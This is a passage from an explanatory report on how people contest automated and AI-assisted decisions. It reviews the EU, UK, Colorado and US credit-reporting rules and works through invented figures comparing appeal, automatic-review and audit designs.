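Individual appeals directly corrected very few of these errors, but defenders of appeals can argue that early rulings expose faults and provide evidence for wider action. The speed-camera case supports this well, since one driver's challenge led to a national search within weeks. In Michigan, the high success rate of appeals was a warning sign for the auditor, and Gray's work for claimants revealed a pattern that no single claimant could have seen. Gray later became the agency's director, according to Bridge Michigan.

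Robodebt gives the argument only partial support. Carney identified the legal flaw 32 months before the government conceded it in court. Murphy thought the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question. The appeals produced the right evidence, but the department had the power and a motive to keep it quiet. National Highways had much less to lose, since refunding a few thousand fines costs far less than returning $751 million.

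The Dutch affair is the strongest evidence against the defence. For eight years, appeals mostly strengthened the rule parents were challenging. They eventually gave the court a chance to change its position, but a parent who lost in 2012 gained nothing from having brought an early case.

These four cases cannot show that appeals are necessary, because faults that nobody challenges are less likely to become public. Some faults do become public without an appeal, as with Cook County's audit of undervalued properties.

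Settling can weaken the signal further, because an organisation that concedes every strong appeal before the hearing can build up a record of wins that makes a faulty system look sound. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Australian agencies made particularly little use of the lessons from cases that ended without a tribunal decision.

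## What laws on automated decisions require

Most of the appeals described so far fall under rules specific to one field, such as property tax or health insurance, but some legislatures have created general rights for people affected by automated decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

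Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefit claimant's right to contest may therefore depend on national law.

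### Which rules apply, and from when

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer treat the decisions it covers as prohibited, with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which followed in February, appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the EU adopts an amendment.

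Another part of the package, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, education and credit. Its rules for high-risk systems in these fields will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

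It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for those systems, so it may have applied since August 2026. But a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They generally allow solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity (Lewis Silkin, *UK data reform becomes reality*, 2026).

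Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October.

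The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, gives people a right to dispute what credit bureaus record about them.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | UK | Colorado | US credit reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2018 | August 2026 or December 2027 | February 2026 | January 2027 | 1971 |
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Decision based on a high-risk system, with a significant adverse effect | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Adverse outcome that an automated output materially influenced | Entry that the person considers wrong or incomplete |
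| Disclosure | The logic involved and the person's data, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Information about the decision | Notice of the decision and the system's role, with more on request | Notice of a refusal, any score used, and access to a free report |
| Reviewer | A person at the organisation | None | A person at the organisation | A person the organisation designates | The credit bureau |
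| Time limit | One month to respond, or three for complex requests | None in Article 86 | None in the list of safeguards | 30 days for the notice; none in the statute for the review | 30 days, or 45 if the person adds information |
| Remedy | Reconsideration; complaint to a regulator or court | Explanation; complaint to a regulator | Reconsideration; complaint to a regulator or court | Data correction and reconsideration; only the state can enforce | Correction or deletion; the person can sue |
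| Organisations must publish appeal figures | No | No | No | No | No |

In all five, the affected person has to make the request.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that has an employee approve each output can claim that a person made the decision. The UK law addresses this by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and it lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful.

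The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that were right, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

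The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal.

The ruling sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. It almost certainly counts if a bank refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores, but probably doesn't if staff approve 40% of them after looking at their files. Cases in between are harder because staff may agree with a score out of habit or because it is usually right. UK courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it, since it came after Brexit.

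Colorado's law avoids much of this problem. It applies even if an employee makes the decision, as long as an automated output, such as a score or ranking, is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, are narrower. They cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer whose recruiters understand a score, consider other information and have the power to reject what the score recommends would fall outside California's rules but could fall within Colorado's.

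However, Colorado's law would not cover many of the systems described in earlier sections. It does not cover property tax valuation, and it explicitly excludes content moderation. Except in employment decisions, most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, so the right to human review would not apply to a tool like nH Predict. The law does apply to public benefits in general, but its exemption for fraud prevention might exclude a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

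In several of these cases, organisations could also argue that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions would not apply because people are involved. UnitedHealth says physicians make its denials, and analysts in Cook County adjust the model's valuations. If their involvement is real, equivalent decisions in Europe would fall outside those rules. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader and also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output.

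### What the organisation must explain

The court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually used to reach the result from their data.

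The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court said it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

In the earlier example, a loan applicant's file included $500 of a stranger's monthly debt payments. A useful explanation would be that the bank would have approved the loan if payments had been $900 instead of $1,400. The applicant would then know which figure to check. The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, so the applicant could find the stranger's debt and ask for its removal. Together, the explanation and the data would provide much of the evidence that a bare explanation lacks.

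A company may still say that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that the company must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. In Colorado, the company can withhold a trade secret if it tells the person that it has done so. Colorado's law does not provide for a neutral party to check the claim when the person makes the request.

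In other respects, Colorado requires more. A company must send a notice within 30 days of an adverse decision, without waiting for a request, that describes in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. This addresses the first point at which a challenge can fail, when people never learn that a decision exists. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require the notice to include:

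- the principal reasons, in specific terms, so that "internal standards" would not be enough;
- any score that was a principal reason, such as a risk of property damage of 82 out of 100, and the data behind it;
- any fact that led to automatic refusal;
- any missing information that the company would need to make a decision.

If asked, the company would have to name each source of the data, including data brokers. A company that could not explain how its system influenced the decision would break the rules, which could discourage companies from using models that nobody can interpret.

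The loan applicant's notice might give a high ratio of debt payments to income as the main reason. Unless the notice identified the stranger's debt, the applicant would need to ask for the underlying data to find it. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the August draft would let people obtain the data used in the decision, including scores and inferences, in a form that helps them decide whether to ask for a correction or review.

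Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so, name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it used. The person can then get a free copy of the report, which may list a stranger's debt by mistake. The lender does not have to explain how it weighed each entry.

### Who reviews, and what they can change

Article 22 contains little detail about the review itself. Official guidance suggests that the organisation should conduct it internally but, as Lyons and colleagues point out, doesn't specify how. They quote law professor Margot Kaminski's concern that a company whose interests differ from its users' may not provide a fair process.

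The UK similarly requires organisations to let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A statutory process for data protection complaints has also been in place since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

Colorado's statute is more demanding. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". These conditions address the risk that reviewers accept whatever the software suggests, although it would be hard to prove from one case that a reviewer had done so.

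According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would add time limits of 10 days for companies to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. Companies would have to suspend the decision in the meantime if possible. The reviewer would have to be independent where feasible and could not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review.

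But the statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose an employer's software rejects 5,000 applicants and each review costs $40. Reviewing every rejection would cost $200,000, which the employer might call unreasonable. If 5% of the applicants ask for a review, the total would be $10,000. A company arguing that reviews are commercially unreasonable should therefore use the likely number of requests, not the number of rejections. The August draft includes a presumption in favour of review for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs.

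The right to correction is also limited, because it covers false facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The loan applicant could have the $500 debt removed but could not demand a different risk score. They would have to ask for reconsideration, and the bank might not recalculate the score.

If the bank refused a review, the applicant could not sue under this law, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce it. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules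 Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The more serious problem for an applicant is that the department is unlikely to prioritize a single refused review.

European law gives individuals more ways to enforce their rights. They can complain to a data protection regulator, go to court and claim compensation. Americans can sue a credit bureau that breaks its duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But a successful dispute corrects the credit report without requiring the lender to reconsider, so the applicant may have to apply again.

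California requires businesses, with some exceptions, to either let people opt out of automated decisions or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Someone who opts out does not have to identify an error or wait for a refusal, but must act before knowing whether the system would have harmed them.

### The dispute over individual rights

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the US should adopt a general right to contest AI decisions. American proposals at the time focused on checking systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban wanted to supplement these checks with an individual right based on the tradition of due process, which lets people answer the case against them before or after an authority acts.

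A right to contest can be a precise rule or a broad standard, and it can guarantee a procedure or a particular outcome. Article 22 is mainly a broad procedural standard, because it gives people a chance to contest a decision but doesn't specify what the reviewer must do. The credit reporting law is closer to a precise rule, since a bureau must delete an entry if it cannot verify it in time. A precise rule is easier for an ordinary person to use, but a broad standard can cover decisions that legislators did not foresee.

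The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu reads Article 22 as a due process right. On this reading, an organisation must disclose whatever a person needs to mount a real challenge, even if the GDPR contains no separate "right to explanation". Lyons and colleagues report that Bayamlıoğlu also argues that the whole decision-making process should be open to challenge. For example, an applicant could argue that the bank recorded the wrong postcode, and also that it should not use postcodes at all. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the link between explaining a decision and contesting it, but does not open the whole process to challenge.

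Critics doubt that such rights help the people who most need them. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information that they lack the time, money or expertise to use. Daniel Solove argues more broadly in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* that individuals cannot control how thousands of organisations use their data, however many rights they have. In *Challenging the Machine* (2024), Landau, Dempsey and colleagues support a right to contest government decisions but acknowledge that people on low incomes find it especially hard to use. Many cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and a formal challenge can take time away from work or caring for relatives.

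Property tax appeals fit the critics' argument well, since owners in Cook County's richest areas appealed about four times as often as those in its poorest. Credit disputes are a counterexample because they are more common among people with low credit scores. An individual right does not have to favour the rich, but Article 22 does little to prevent it from doing so.

The papers' titles overstate how much the two sides disagree about institutions. Kaminski and Urban do not want individual appeals to replace audits, and Edwards and Veale also recommend measures that do not depend on individuals, such as impact assessments and certification. They disagree mainly about how much to expect from the individual right, and Robodebt and the speed-camera fault support opposite answers.

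Lyons and colleagues describe Marco Almada's "contestability by design", which aims to make challenges less necessary. People who represent those affected help to design the system and find its risks before anyone receives a decision. Landau and colleagues recommend testing the appeal process on realistic cases before launch, and being ready to withdraw a system that people cannot effectively challenge.

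### How often people use these rights

There appear to be no reliable figures on how often people contest decisions under Article 22. The GDPR does not require organisations to count the decisions, the challenges or the outcomes. Court cases and regulators' decisions are a poor substitute, because they leave out everyone who settled with the organisation or gave up. The UK's replacement for Article 22 has the same gap and has been in force for less than a year. Colorado's right has not yet taken effect, and Article 86 is too new to have a useful record.

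Credit reporting has better data, with the roughly 8 million disputes a year mentioned earlier. This volume shows that people use a right on a large scale when it is free, familiar and tied to a document they can check. It is not an appeal rate, because one person can file several disputes and most reports may contain nothing to dispute.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish complaint figures, which researchers can use to compare services. European banks and employers that use automated decisions have no similar duty. If a bank told its regulator that nobody had contested a score that year, the regulator could not tell whether the scores were accurate, the notices were obscure or the applicants had given up.

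Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges and treat a high rate as a possible sign of flaws. A low rate also needs checking, because it can mean that people never received proper notice, as happened in Michigan.

### What most of the texts leave out

None of the five rights provides an automatic review of an adverse decision. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Article 86 does not trigger a new review of a refusal. Colorado sets a detailed standard for reviewers, but it applies only after someone asks for a review. Medicare Advantage goes further than these general laws by providing an automatic outside review, but only after a first appeal.

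These laws also give appellants little help. The GDPR allows people to authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, but does not fund one. Colorado's draft rules would make appeals easier to request by requiring plain language, an online link and a process with few steps, but would not provide anyone to collect evidence or argue the case. The Indianapolis experiment suggests that clear instructions alone may not be enough.

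The laws do more to correct data than to correct decisions. Under the GDPR, an organisation must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and regulators can order it to change unlawful practices. The AI Act requires providers to correct high-risk systems that don't comply with its rules. These duties could stop a fault from affecting more people. However, none of the rights in the table requires an organisation that loses one challenge to find and reopen every past decision with the same fault.

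Records would make such a search possible. Landau and colleagues argue that an agency should be able to reproduce a decision with the same inputs and the same version of the system. Colorado requires companies to keep, for at least three years, records showing compliance, which may include version numbers and change logs. Three years could be too short. Under a three-year minimum, the Australian government could have deleted its records of Robodebt's first 16 months before it conceded that debts calculated from averaged income were invalid.

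None of these laws requires organisations to report appeals and their outcomes by income, race or other group. Colorado's attorney general must report each January on enforcement actions and the time given to companies to fix violations, but that duty starts in 2028 and expires at the beginning of 2030, so there will be only two reports. These will not include the number of requests for human review. Reporting by group would raise privacy problems, because a bank may not know an applicant's ethnicity and may have good reason not to ask. Comparing census areas, as the Cook County Treasurer's Office did, avoids collecting such data from appellants.

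## Designing an appeal provision: a worked example

The general laws set only a minimum, so whoever drafts an appeal provision has to decide most of its content. To compare the options, suppose an AI system assesses people for loans or benefits and produces 100,000 adverse results, of which 10,000 are wrong. Groups A and B each have half of the adverse results and half of the errors, but people in A have more time, money and help. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong results they look at and mistakenly reverse 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, and a drafter should replace them with estimates for the real system.

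### Appeals on request, with and without help

Design 1 gives people only a right to appeal. Of the people with wrong results, 40% in A and 10% in B file a total of 2,500 appeals. Another 4,500 appeals come from the 5% of people with sound results who file. Reviewers correct 1,600 errors in A and 400 in B, and wrongly reverse 450 sound results. This leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 original errors in place, although the published overturn rate of 35% (2,450 of 7,000) looks good.

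Publishing the overturn rate by group could mislead people further. The system's error rate is the same for both groups, but the overturn rate is 43% in A and 23% in B, because so few people in B with good cases appeal. Anyone who took the overturn rate for an error rate would wrongly conclude that the system makes fewer mistakes about B.

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals correct mistakes efficiently because people have some idea whether the decision was wrong, so reviewers need to look at only some of the cases. In Design 1, reviewers make one correction for about every 2.7 reviews in group A and every 6.9 in group B, compared with every 12.5 if they picked results at random. Shavell's argument therefore holds for both groups, but much more strongly for A.

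Design 2 adds help with filing, which raises the share of people with wrong results who file to 50% in A and 15% in B. Reviewers correct 2,600 errors, 2,000 in A and 600 in B. The gap between the groups widens from 1,200 to 1,400 corrections, even though corrections grow by half in B and only a quarter in A. This is a realistic risk, since the chatbot in Dallas County also seemed to help owners of cheaper homes less. Offering the help only in B would shrink the gap to 1,000, but 400 fewer people in A would get a correction.

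### Automatic review of the least certain results

In Design 3, reviewers first check the 20,000 results about which the model is least certain, without waiting for appeals. Suppose these contain half of all errors, 2,500 from each group. Reviewers correct 2,000 in each. That leaves 3,000 errors per group, including those the reviewers missed. People then appeal at the same rates as in Design 1, and appeals correct another 960 errors in A and 240 in B. In total, Design 3 corrects 5,200 errors (2,960 in A and 2,240 in B).

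The result depends on the model's certainty being equally reliable for both groups. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the results it gives 90% certainty are right. If the model is overconfident about B, many of B's errors will be among the results that nobody checks. Suppose the 20,000 results contain 4,000 of A's errors but only 1,000 of B's. After appeals, 3,776 errors in A and 1,136 in B have been corrected. Total corrections fall by only 6%, to 4,912, but the gap between the groups grows from 720 to 2,640, more than twice the gap under Design 1.

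Research on models that leave uncertain cases to people suggests that this can happen. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that setting aside more of the uncertain cases could raise average accuracy on the rest while lowering it for the worst-served group. Models trained to be about equally accurate for every group when deciding all cases largely avoided this. A different problem, described in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), is that uncertainty often clusters in under-represented groups, so their members get unaided human decisions while others get decisions made with AI. In Design 3 this could help B, because reviewers can only improve an adverse result, but it could also make B wait longer.

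An organisation can test calibration by auditing the results it did not review. If half of the 20,000 reviewed results came from each group, a random sample of 400 unreviewed results per group would contain about 10 errors for group A and 40 for group B. Accurate auditors would easily notice that difference.

The US government already runs something like Design 3 for disability benefits, but mainly to catch wrong approvals. Federal law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of state agencies' approvals before they take effect, and a predictive model selects those most likely to be wrong. According to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers checked about 358,000 approvals in the 2024 financial year, at a direct cost of about $60 million, or $170 each. They returned 4.1% to the states,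 which changed 1.6%.

At that yield, 20,000 automatic reviews would correct 320 errors, not 4,000. This probably understates what the design would achieve, because an agency that must review half of all approvals cannot concentrate on the most doubtful ones, and denials may contain more errors than approvals. But a drafter should find out how well the model's certainty predicts errors before relying on this design. The Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* describes a similar model-based review of denials, but that review is discretionary, so the law requires the agency to look for errors that cost the government money but not for those that cost claimants money.

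### An audit that finds a common cause

In Design 4, auditors re-decide 1,000 results chosen at random. About 100 are wrong, and about 60 of those have the same cause, such as a data feed that assigns people the debts of strangers who share their name. The organisation repairs the feed and reruns all 100,000 cases, which corrects 6,000 errors without anyone having to appeal. If the fault affected both groups equally, each group gets 3,000 corrections.

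The other 4,000 errors remain, and the audit is unlikely to reveal rarer faults. A fault that caused 100 of the 10,000 errors would appear in the sample once on average, with about an 8% chance of appearing three or more times. Auditors also need to be more accurate than the reviewers in this example, who would report an error rate of 17%.

US unemployment insurance has an audit of this kind. Each year the Department of Labor's programme examines at least 150 denials of each of three types per state, using new interviews as well as the files. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the past ten years. In 2023, before the audit was complete, state agencies had resolved 13% of improper denials based on past earnings, 10% of those based on matters such as job search, and 2% of those based on why the worker left the job. Some workers may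 have won an appeal later, but these are among the few figures that come close to a correction rate.

In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in the agency's denials based on earnings, so it is realistic to look for one dominant cause. However, the agency's normal procedures could not have detected 73% of the improper denials, perhaps because the mistakes came from employers and workers. Rerunning those cases on the same wage records would produce the same denials.

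### Reviewer hours

The table assumes one hour for each appeal or automatic review, three hours for each audited case, and 1,000 hours to trace the common fault and check the rerun.

| Design | Corrected in A | Corrected in B | Sound results wrongly reversed | Reviewer hours | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appeal on request | 1,600 | 400 | 450 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| 2. Added help | 2,000 | 600 | 450 | 7,750 | 3.0 |
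| 3. Automatic review, then appeals | 2,960 | 2,240 | about 1,940 | 25,925 | 5.0 |
| 4. Audit and rerun | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 followed by 1 | 3,640 | 3,160 | 450 | 9,500 | 1.4 |

The table understates the hours per correction for Design 2 because it leaves out the helpers' time. Half an hour of help for each appellant would raise the figure to about 4.5 hours. The table also assumes that help attracts no additional weak cases. Design 4 takes few hours per correction only because errors share a common cause. If every error had its own cause, the audit would correct at most the 100 or so errors in the sample, at about 30 hours each.

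Auditing first and then allowing appeals corrects 6,800 errors, more than three times as many as appeals alone. The overturn rate falls from 35% to 23% because the audit has already resolved many of the strongest cases. A regulator who took the lower rate as a sign of harsher reviewers would penalise the better system.

### Notice and deadline

The argument for a full notice is that people cannot appeal a result they have not heard about. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also calls for clear eligibility rules and plain language. But people may not read a long notice, and one that encourages appeals too strongly could attract weak cases. A one-page notice with the result, the main facts behind it, the appeal deadline and a link to the full file would address most of these concerns.

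The notice should also tell people what they must keep doing while they wait. O'Rourke notes that unemployed workers who appeal may not realise they need to keep filing weekly claims. If they stop, they may not be paid for those weeks even if they win. In Massachusetts, unclaimed weeks explained over 8% of the errors in denials based on why a worker left a job.

A notice is probably failing if people with wrong results are no more likely to appeal than people with correct ones, as may have happened in Michigan. Auditors can check by asking people in their sample whether they remember receiving the notice.

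Short deadlines let everyone plan and give reviewers fresher evidence. Longer ones help people who were ill, had moved house or needed a document from somebody else. One compromise is a fixed period that starts when the person receives the notice, with extensions for good reasons. To check whether the deadline is too short, the organisation can review a sample of the appeals that missed it. If reviewers would have overturned the decision in as large a share of these as of the appeals made on time, the deadline is excluding good cases.

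A deadline for appellants should not stop the organisation from correcting errors it finds on its own. In Georgia, more than a quarter of the improper denials that auditors found could not lead to payment. O'Rourke thinks this was probably because of rules that make old decisions final. Reviewers need a deadline too, because otherwise an organisation can defeat an appeal by never answering it.

### Fee

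Supporters of fees argue that appellants should pay some of the cost of an appeal and that fees discourage hopeless cases. The British government gave similar reasons in 2013, when it began charging people £390 or £1,200 to take an employer to a tribunal. It also hoped that fees would encourage earlier settlements.

Claims then fell by up to 70%, according to New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017). If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the success rate should have risen, but it was consistently lower, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Quashes Employment Tribunal Fees*. Changes in which cases employers settled could explain part of this. The UK Supreme Court unanimously struck down the fees in *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017). It accepted that the government's aims were legitimate, but found that the fees made it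 irrational to pursue small claims, even for people who could afford the fees and might get the money back.

A fall in appeals without a rise in the overturn rate suggests that the fee, like a longer form, is deterring strong cases as well as weak ones. A safer way to recover costs is to charge only companies that file many appeals, and only after their first few.

### Evidence

An appeal provision needs one standard of evidence for opening a review and another for changing the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that evidence should trigger a review if it shows "a serious possibility of error". This would let people open a review when they can see that something is wrong but cannot yet prove it. A stricter opening standard would save reviewers' time, but people would need more proof, and the organisation holds most of it.

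For changing the result, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation by its own standards:

- **False data:** the person proves that a recorded fact is wrong, and the model gives a different result with the correct one.
- **Missing facts:** the person supplies something the model never considered, such as drafts that show a student wrote an essay.
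- **Disagreement between models:** other models that the organisation could equally well have chosen give a different result.

The third is unusual because the appellant cannot produce it. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Suppose an organisation trains 100 about equally accurate models that differ only in these choices. If 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve, either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong about what the applicant's data justify. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell people about this disagreement. The disagreement could also help organisations select cases for automatic review, although models that share a faulty data source may all give the same wrong answer.

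Organisations may object that producing this evidence is expensive and could expose trade secrets or other people's data. Giving people only their own data and a limited number of reruns reduces those risks. The evidence rules are failing if reviewers reject many appeals for lack of proof and an audit finds that the organisation had the proof in its files.

### Reviewer

Internal reviewers know the system, work quickly and can report faults to the staff who maintain it, but they work for the organisation that would have to admit the mistake. External reviewers are more independent, but they cost more and may lack access to the system. A provision can use both by sending every decision that internal reviewers uphold to an external reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does, or only a random sample if reviewing them all would cost too much.

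Independent reviewers also need standards for what counts as a good case. Without them, reviewers have unlimited discretion in what Stewart calls a "forum without standards". To detect this problem, the organisation should assign cases to reviewers at random and compare their overturn rates. If the average is 35% and each reviewer decides 200 cases, the rates will usually fall between about 28% and 42% if they differ only by chance. Rates of 15% and 60% would mean that the outcome depends heavily on which reviewer decides the case.

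Reviewers' corrections can also be mistaken. Reviews reversed roughly 5,700 disability approvals in 2024, and the Social Security Administration expects only about 3,200 of those reversals to stand after claimants appeal. New evidence may explain some of the difference. Anyone who loses a favourable result because of a review should therefore have a right to appeal too.

### Suspending the decision during an appeal

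If the decision takes effect immediately, a person may lose a home or go without treatment before winning the appeal. Suspending the decision during the appeal prevents this harm, but it also gives people whose adverse results are sound a reason to file, because they benefit from each week of delay. In Design 1, if suspension raised the share of these people who file from 5% to 20%, reviewers would face 20,500 appeals instead of 7,000, and everyone would wait longer.

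The provision could suspend decisions automatically when the harm would be hard to undo, and otherwise let a reviewer decide within a few days whether to suspend them. Colorado's draft rules would require suspension where possible. Another option is to complete any automatic review before the result takes effect, as the disability programme does for approvals.

The data are worth watching for signs of two opposite problems. If people file many appeals without evidence and withdraw them just before a ruling, they may be appealing to cause delay. The organisation may be suspending too few decisions if many successful appellants had already suffered lasting harm.

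### Remedy

At a minimum, a successful appeal should change the record, the result and anything that followed from it. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but does not update its file. An organisation can measure this failure by sampling successful appeals after 60 days to see whether the person has received the money or service.

It is harder to decide when one successful appeal should reopen other people's cases. Reopening them helps people who never filed, and the audit in Design 4 shows that it can take few resources. But it can also unsettle other people, such as taxpayers who would have to pay more, and rerunning the decisions may turn some favourable results into adverse ones. A provision could require a search for similar cases whenever reviewers find a faulty rule or data source, and allow the rerun to change past results only in the person's favour.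 If appeals keep succeeding because of a fault that reviewers identified months ago, the organisation is not making these wider corrections.

### Reporting

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that resulted. The figures in this example are a reason to add the audited error rate and the correction rate, both broken down by area or group. Organisations will worry about privacy where numbers are small, which combining small groups would address. They will also worry about headlines that treat the overturn rate as an error rate, and publishing the audited error rate alongside it would help with that.

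A stronger objection is that staff may work to improve the published number rather than the decisions. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases at the US board that hears veterans' appeals. Attorneys there checked a random 5–10% of draft decisions for legal errors, so that judges could correct them before issuing the decisions. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won reversals. The researchers concluded from internal records that the programme's target for measured accuracy had worked against correcting errors.

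One safeguard is to separate correcting errors from grading staff. In the federal reviews of disability denials, state agencies must correct every error that reviewers find, but these errors do not count against their accuracy scores. Occasional outside audits also help, even small ones. According to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*, federal auditors examined a random sample of 225 people whom staff had referred for possible benefit sanctions and found errors in 168 cases. If an organisation's own accuracy figures improve but outside audits find as many errors as before, the figures are misleading.

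### Cost, weak appeals and gaming

The cost objection is strongest when each error is small. At $60 an hour, a correction costs $210 under Design 1, which is hard to justify for a $75 overcharge. A correction through the audit and rerun costs about $40. Individual review is easier to defend when a lot is at stake. Including appeals, the disability reviews cost about $23,000 for each reversal that lasts, but each such reversal saves the government roughly $290,000. A wrong denial can cost a claimant a similar amount, so the same reasoning could justify reviewing denials.

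Cheap AI writing tools strengthen the objection that people will file frivolous appeals. UK local government lawyers say most complaints are now ten times as long and that one ran to about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. Some letters cite foreign cases that do not apply in the UK, but staff still have to check them for a genuine grievance.

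How much AI has increased the number of complaints is less certain. New individual claims at employment tribunals rose by 28% in a year, but judges described the evidence that AI may be making claims more complex as anecdotal, according to *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026). Complaints to the Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% in two years, partly because of housing reform and greater awareness of rights, according to *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026). *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that a growing caseload can also mean that more people have access to justice.

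Suppose that in Design 1, AI raises the share of people with sound results who appeal from 5% to 15%. Reviewers then receive 16,000 appeals, and each correction takes 8 hours instead of 3.5.

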